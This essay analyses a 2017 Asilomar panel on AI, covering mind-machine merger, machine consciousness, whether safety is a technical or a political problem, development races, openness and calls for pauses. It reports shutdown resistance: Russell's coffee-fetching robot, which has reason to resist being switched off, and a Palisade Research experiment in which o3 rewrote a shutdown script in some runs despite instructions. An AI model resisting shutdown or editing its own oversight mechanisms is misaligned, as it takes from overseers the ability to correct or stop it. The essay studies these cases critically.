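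When people object that only the wealthy will have these tools, Kurzweil replies, "Yeah, like smartphones, of which there are three billion." He expects the price of information technology to halve every year. Suppose an interface costs $50,000 at first. At that rate, it would take a little over nine years to reach $75, the price of the cheap African smartphone in his example. He also forecasts a millionfold gain in intelligence between 2029 and 2045, which implies a gain of about 3,000-fold in the same nine years. The poor would eventually get interfaces, but the first buyers would already have had years to arrange the world as they liked. Phones spread without this problem because an early phone didn't make its owner thousands of times more intelligent than other people. The wait could also be longer than nine years, because the price of surgery may not fall as fast as the price of chips.

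The fourth premise gets the least attention and may be the weakest. Someone who wants the most capable system has little reason to include a slow human part. The Penn Today interview *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* uses surgery as an example. An interface might turn a doctor into a super-surgeon, but it may be better to build the intelligence into the device and have the doctor merely point out the tumour. The speaker doubts that running everything through people will work, because "humans aren't very good at high bandwidth input/output". In chess, a person working with a program could beat the program alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but programs are now so strong that the human partner mostly gets in the way.

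Kurzweil replies that AI is "not some invasion from Mars" but emerges from our own civilisation. He is right about its origin, but it doesn't follow that AI will remain part of us, any more than a company remains part of its founder.

### Consciousness

Chalmers raised a worry on the panel that applies even if AI does what we ask. About 22 minutes in, as Big Think's *Automation Nightmare* quotes him, he imagined a world full of superhuman AI systems, "none of whom is conscious". Many people think a life without subjective experience has no meaning or value. If they are right, he said, such a world "would just be a 0 outcome", perhaps not terribly negative but still among the worst possible. Since we have no complete theory of consciousness and know the human case best, he suggested we may have to make AI human-like to be as confident as possible that it is conscious.

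In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil accepts that no scientific test can settle whether something is conscious. He makes what he calls a leap of faith: if a machine convinces us when it talks about its experiences, he will accept it as a conscious person. This standard was more reasonable for the machine he had in mind, whose design would follow the brain, than it is for a language model, which has learned from billions of human sentences and can talk convincingly about pain whether or not it feels any.

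Nautilus' *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* agrees that we can't be sure which machines are conscious without a verified theory, but it opposes building conscious ones and warns that we might do so by accident. This is nearly the reverse of Chalmers's advice. The choice depends partly on whether it would be worse to fill the future with machines that feel nothing or to create machines that can suffer. Chalmers's proposal reduces the first risk by increasing the second.

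Merger might not avoid the problem, even though the people who merge are conscious to begin with. A merged person could remain vividly conscious in the old part of the mind while the new part, which did nearly all the thinking, felt nothing. Chalmers has argued that if a surgeon replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, the person's experience would not fade. He thinks it would be very strange for someone to go on sincerely describing a bright red while seeing almost nothing. But his argument is about exact replacements, and Kurzweil's cloud would be an addition with no biological original to match. Asking the person might not settle whether the new part was conscious, since we already can't report on most of what goes on in our own brains.

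## Whether safety is a technical or a political problem

Kurzweil also made an argument about safety on the panel that would hold even if nobody ever merged with a machine. In Guerreschi's transcription, it goes roughly like this:

1. Technologists should do everything they can to make AI safe and beneficial.
2. Suppose they succeed completely.
3. A totalitarian government, ruling the world or part of it, could still turn that AI to evil ends.
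4. So part of the work lies in "politics and social policy".

He left the audience to work out most of the third step, saying only that we would have "let the political system become totalitarian and evil". Whether that step follows depends on what a safe AI does when a dictator gives it an order. If it obeys its owner, the dictator can use it to watch everyone, and the argument works. If it refuses, the dictator needs engineers to retrain it. But someone had to decide beforehand which orders an AI should refuse, and people disagree about that, so the problem is still partly political.

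The argument shows that technical success isn't enough, but not that it is likely. If p is the chance that engineers make AI safe, and q is the chance that people then put it to good use, the chance of a good outcome is p × q. An extra percentage point of q is worth more the higher p is, so politics looks most important when p is 1, as Kurzweil's thought experiment assumes. If p were 0.1 and q were 0.5, an extra point of p would do five times as much good as an extra point of q.

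On stage, Kurzweil claimed only that politics was "a part of the struggle", but he made a stronger claim in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). When Ford asked whether he took the alignment problem seriously, Kurzweil replied that the key issue was that humans "don't all have aligned goals with each other". He concluded that the best way to make AI safe is to attend to how we govern ourselves.

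This stronger claim also depends on the premise that AI will be so much a part of us that making it ethical is the same task as making people ethical. No account of the panel has Kurzweil saying this, though he comes close elsewhere. In interviews he calls AI an enhancement of who we are. In a 2023 talk reported by COSM, he argued that we create AI from our own values, which would mean that AI will be good if we are.

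### Russell on the wrong objective

Russell's keynote the day before had a different emphasis. Russell (2017) pointed out in *Provably Beneficial AI* that AI research, like economics and control theory, assumes that someone outside the system supplies its objective. If that objective is slightly wrong, a more capable system is better at achieving something we don't want, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for.

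Nearly any objective gives a system reasons to keep existing and to acquire resources. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is true whoever owns the robot, so a decent government that gave it the wrong objective would have the same trouble as a dictator.

In slides from 2020, Russell gave the example of a social media algorithm that maximises clicks. It can learn what people want, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Kurzweil could answer that companies chose clicks because advertising pays, and that legislators could make them choose something else. But the legislators would have to name a better objective, and Russell argues that we can't specify one completely and correctly.

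Russell's remedy is to give the robot no fixed objective. It should try to realise human values, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Russell states a theorem that such a robot has an incentive to let people switch it off, and a small example shows why. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action would benefit its owner by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm him by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, he will allow it only when it benefits him, which raises the average to 6.

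The robot gains because the owner knows something it doesn't. It would gain nothing if it were already certain, and it gains less from an owner who makes mistakes. If he judged wrongly 40% of the time, the average would fall back to 2, and the robot would do just as well ignoring him. The owner's mistakes matter because Russell's own reasons for pessimism include humans being irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

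He also calls them heterogeneous, which leads to the problem Kurzweil raised. A robot that serves human values has to weigh one person's against another's, and a theorem about one robot and one owner doesn't cover that. So Kurzweil was right to tell Ford that our conflicting goals are a serious matter. But that didn't answer Ford's question, because people who agreed about everything could still build a machine that did something other than what they wanted.

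A 2025 experiment illustrates the difference. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. In some runs the model rewrote the shutdown script and carried on. It did this in 7 runs out of 100 even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Perhaps its training had rewarded solving problems more than following instructions. The stakes were trivial and the researchers set up the situation, so this is far from a machine seizing power. But nobody with bad values was involved, and the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so learning what people value evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it.

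### Buying time

Bostrom was mainly concerned with how a race could ruin a technical solution that would otherwise have worked. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a talk he gave shortly before the panel, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of the next one if developers kept their work to themselves, a few months ahead if they were very open, and not ahead if they shared everything.

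He then described conditions under which a short lead would mean "doom". One is that making a finished AI safe takes significant extra work. If that work takes six months and the lead is only three months, a careful developer will lose to one that skips it. Another is that an AI performs worse when its owner runs it safely. A developer that is a year ahead but has to proceed at half speed will lose its lead in two years.

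On the panel he said the speed of AI progress was hard to change because big forces were driving it. He said the most useful thing might be to ensure that whoever reached superintelligence first had enough of a lead to slow down "for a few months".

Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to agree on safety procedures, such as taking three years to verify their systems. He feared a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it adds nothing to capability and may hold it back. He expected coordination to be even harder among national governments. Three years is longer than any lead in Bostrom's talk, so a developer that paused alone to verify its systems would probably be overtaken. Hassabis's plan therefore requires rivals to join the agreement, unlike Bostrom's, which needs only one careful developer that is far enough ahead.

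Big Think reports that Musk wanted wide access to AI because a small group with sole control of it could become "dictators". He quoted Lord Acton on freedom as the distribution of power. Guerreschi also quotes an unnamed speaker who favours regulation. The speaker calls regulators "a bit of a buzz kill" but says AI is a public risk, like aircraft, cars, drugs and food. This was almost certainly Musk, since the speaker adds that he deals with such regulators all the time.

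The MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked the panel whether AI tends towards a winner-take-all outcome, in which whoever is ahead can pull further ahead. If it does, access won't stay wide unless somebody enforces it. In *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, a 2019 interview with Palladium, Tallinn suggested that enforcement might start with computing hardware. Large collections of chips are much easier for an inspector to find than an algorithm.

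### One careful leader or billions of users

Kurzweil's view on this question was closest to Musk's. In 2014 Time published his essay "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", a reply to warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking. He wrote that real AI is "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", unlike in films, where one or two groups fight over "the AI". In 2017 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that open-source data and algorithms were generally a good idea, and he praised Google for releasing its machine learning software TensorFlow.

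Openness is hard to combine with Bostrom's careful leader, because it uses up the lead that the leader needs in order to slow down. But a single developer with a long lead is the concentration of power that Kurzweil's thought experiment should make us fear. Bostrom saw this danger and proposed openness for the time being, with trusted leading groups later pooling their research and withholding results until they were safe to share. The groups would also make a credible commitment to share the benefits and the influence. That commitment is the weak point, because it's unclear who could enforce it once only one group has superintelligence.

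Whether it is safer for one owner to control a powerful technology or for many groups to have it depends mostly on whether attack or defence is easier. Bostrom's talk included what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that at some level of technology any small, reasonably competent group could destroy the world. Suppose 10,000 groups had such a technology and each had a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. There would be about a 63% chance that at least one would use it that year. A single owner with a 10% chance of becoming a tyrant would be safer. But if the other 9,999 groups could contain the damage, wide distribution would be much safer.

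Kurzweil himself told Thompson that bioterrorists could reprogram a virus to be deadlier, more contagious and harder to detect. That example is awkward for his 2014 essay, in which he took comfort from the long decline in violence. The decline reflects how often people have killed each other with the weapons they had, so it is much weaker evidence of what one person could do with a new one.

Kurzweil's premise that AI is in billions of hands also confuses using AI with controlling it, since owning a phone only lets people use it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading companies and a couple of national leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed to. If he is even roughly right, hardly any of the billions of people who can use AI have a say in where it goes. That would make Kurzweil's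 worry about politics more urgent and his reassurance about distribution much less convincing.

### The precedent from biotechnology

Kurzweil's main evidence that people can manage a dangerous technology is an earlier meeting at Asilomar, where biologists met in 1975 to work out how to handle recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. He has said that their guidelines, which the field has revised ever since, prevented any significant problem for 39 years. In 2017 he said the number of people harmed by abuse of biotechnology was zero, and a year later he told Ford it was "close to zero". The second figure is easier to defend, because an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999.

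The precedent was a success, but it fits his views less well than he suggests. At the Council on Foreign Relations he called banning AI and slowing it down "extremes", and said the right approach was to guide it. But the biologists did slow down. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and the meeting at Asilomar set the conditions for restarting them.

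The biologists also had an easier job. Public agencies paid for much of the research, so they could attach rules to the money, whereas AI companies mostly raise their own. Kurzweil says people have to keep reinventing the guidelines as the technology gets more powerful. If AI improves as fast as he expects, they would have to do so very often.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The 2017 conference was meant to do for AI what the earlier one had done for biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, the last five of which concern the longer term. Under these five, people should not assume upper limits on what AI will be able to do, should plan for AI with care that matches its importance, and should take precautions in proportion to the expected size of the risks. AI that improves or copies itself must be subject to "strict safety and control measures".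 Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and benefit all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The earlier Asilomar principles cover both Russell's concern and Kurzweil's. Principle 10 calls for assurance that highly autonomous systems will stay aligned with human values. Under Principle 17, the power of those who control advanced AI should improve rather than subvert the civic processes a healthy society depends on, which is close to what Kurzweil said on stage. Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate, as Hassabis hoped they would, to avoid cutting corners on safety.

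Kurzweil signed the Principles, along with Musk, Hassabis and Russell. He told Thompson that "we all signed off on" them but that many were "somewhat vague". He told Ford that they needed further development.

The Asilomar Principles are vague, which is probably why so many people could sign them. Principle 22 doesn't specify which control measures count as strict or who should check them. Principle 23 rules out superintelligence for the benefit of one organisation, but leaves open whether one organisation may build it. Bostrom and Kurzweil could therefore both agree to it without resolving any disagreement between them. California's legislature endorsed the Principles in 2018, but they create no enforceable rules, as the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges. Musk and Hassabis have since competed to build more capable AI.

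### Slowing down, and who decides

In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Tallinn signed it. Kurzweil didn't, and explained on his website that the criterion was too vague and that those who paused could fall far behind those who refused. Hassabis had described the same race on the panel as a reason to seek an agreement, whereas Kurzweil thought it was a reason to doubt that one would work.

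Kurzweil also thinks delay harms people, and speaks of a "moral imperative" to continue because AI can help overcome disease and poverty. Bostrom has since moved somewhat closer to his view. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a calculation in which developing superintelligence raises people's expected lifespan even if the chance of extinction is as high as 97%. For someone with 40 years left, for example, a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Even so, Bostrom usually finds a delay at the end of development worthwhile, typically for months or a few years, so he still wants the pause he asked for on the panel.

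Others now want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the group's plan as a verified slowdown by the United States and China, combined with transparency and wide access to AI. The plan would remove much of the conflict between Bostrom and Kurzweil, because openness puts a careful developer at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to slow down too. But it would do nothing about small groups with dangerous technology, and it would require two governments that distrust each other to agree to inspections.

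Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks alignment is probably solvable given enough time, but that on the present course there won't be enough. If so, politics matters to safety even before anyone has built a safe AI, because it determines how much time engineers have. This is a stronger case for political work than Kurzweil made on the panel, but it depends on slowing development, which he opposes. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence also treats safety as both a technical and a political problem. It would keep the ban until there is broad scientific agreement that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 106,000 people have signed it, compared with 5,720 for the Asilomar Principles.

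Kurzweil's own view has changed less, though in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he treats misaligned AI as a danger separate from human misuse, which he had not done in his answer to Ford. In January 2026 he opened a debate that the Human+ AI Project had framed as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The organisers, whose optimism was much like Kurzweil's, argued that Yudkowsky ignores the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

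When Thompson asked him in 2017 about the state of American democracy, Kurzweil said he would be more concerned if the country moved towards totalitarianism, but he didn't see that happening. In February 2026 the US Department of War gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This contract dispute was a mild version of the situation Kurzweil asked the audience to imagine, since it concerned what a government may do with an AI that works as intended, and the limits were a company's own policy. It was still far from totalitarian rule, and Anthropic was free to refuse in public. Tegmark responded that lawmakers should write such limits into law. Kurzweil had said much the same about AI guidelines nine years earlier, citing the biologists' rules as a model because many of them had become law.
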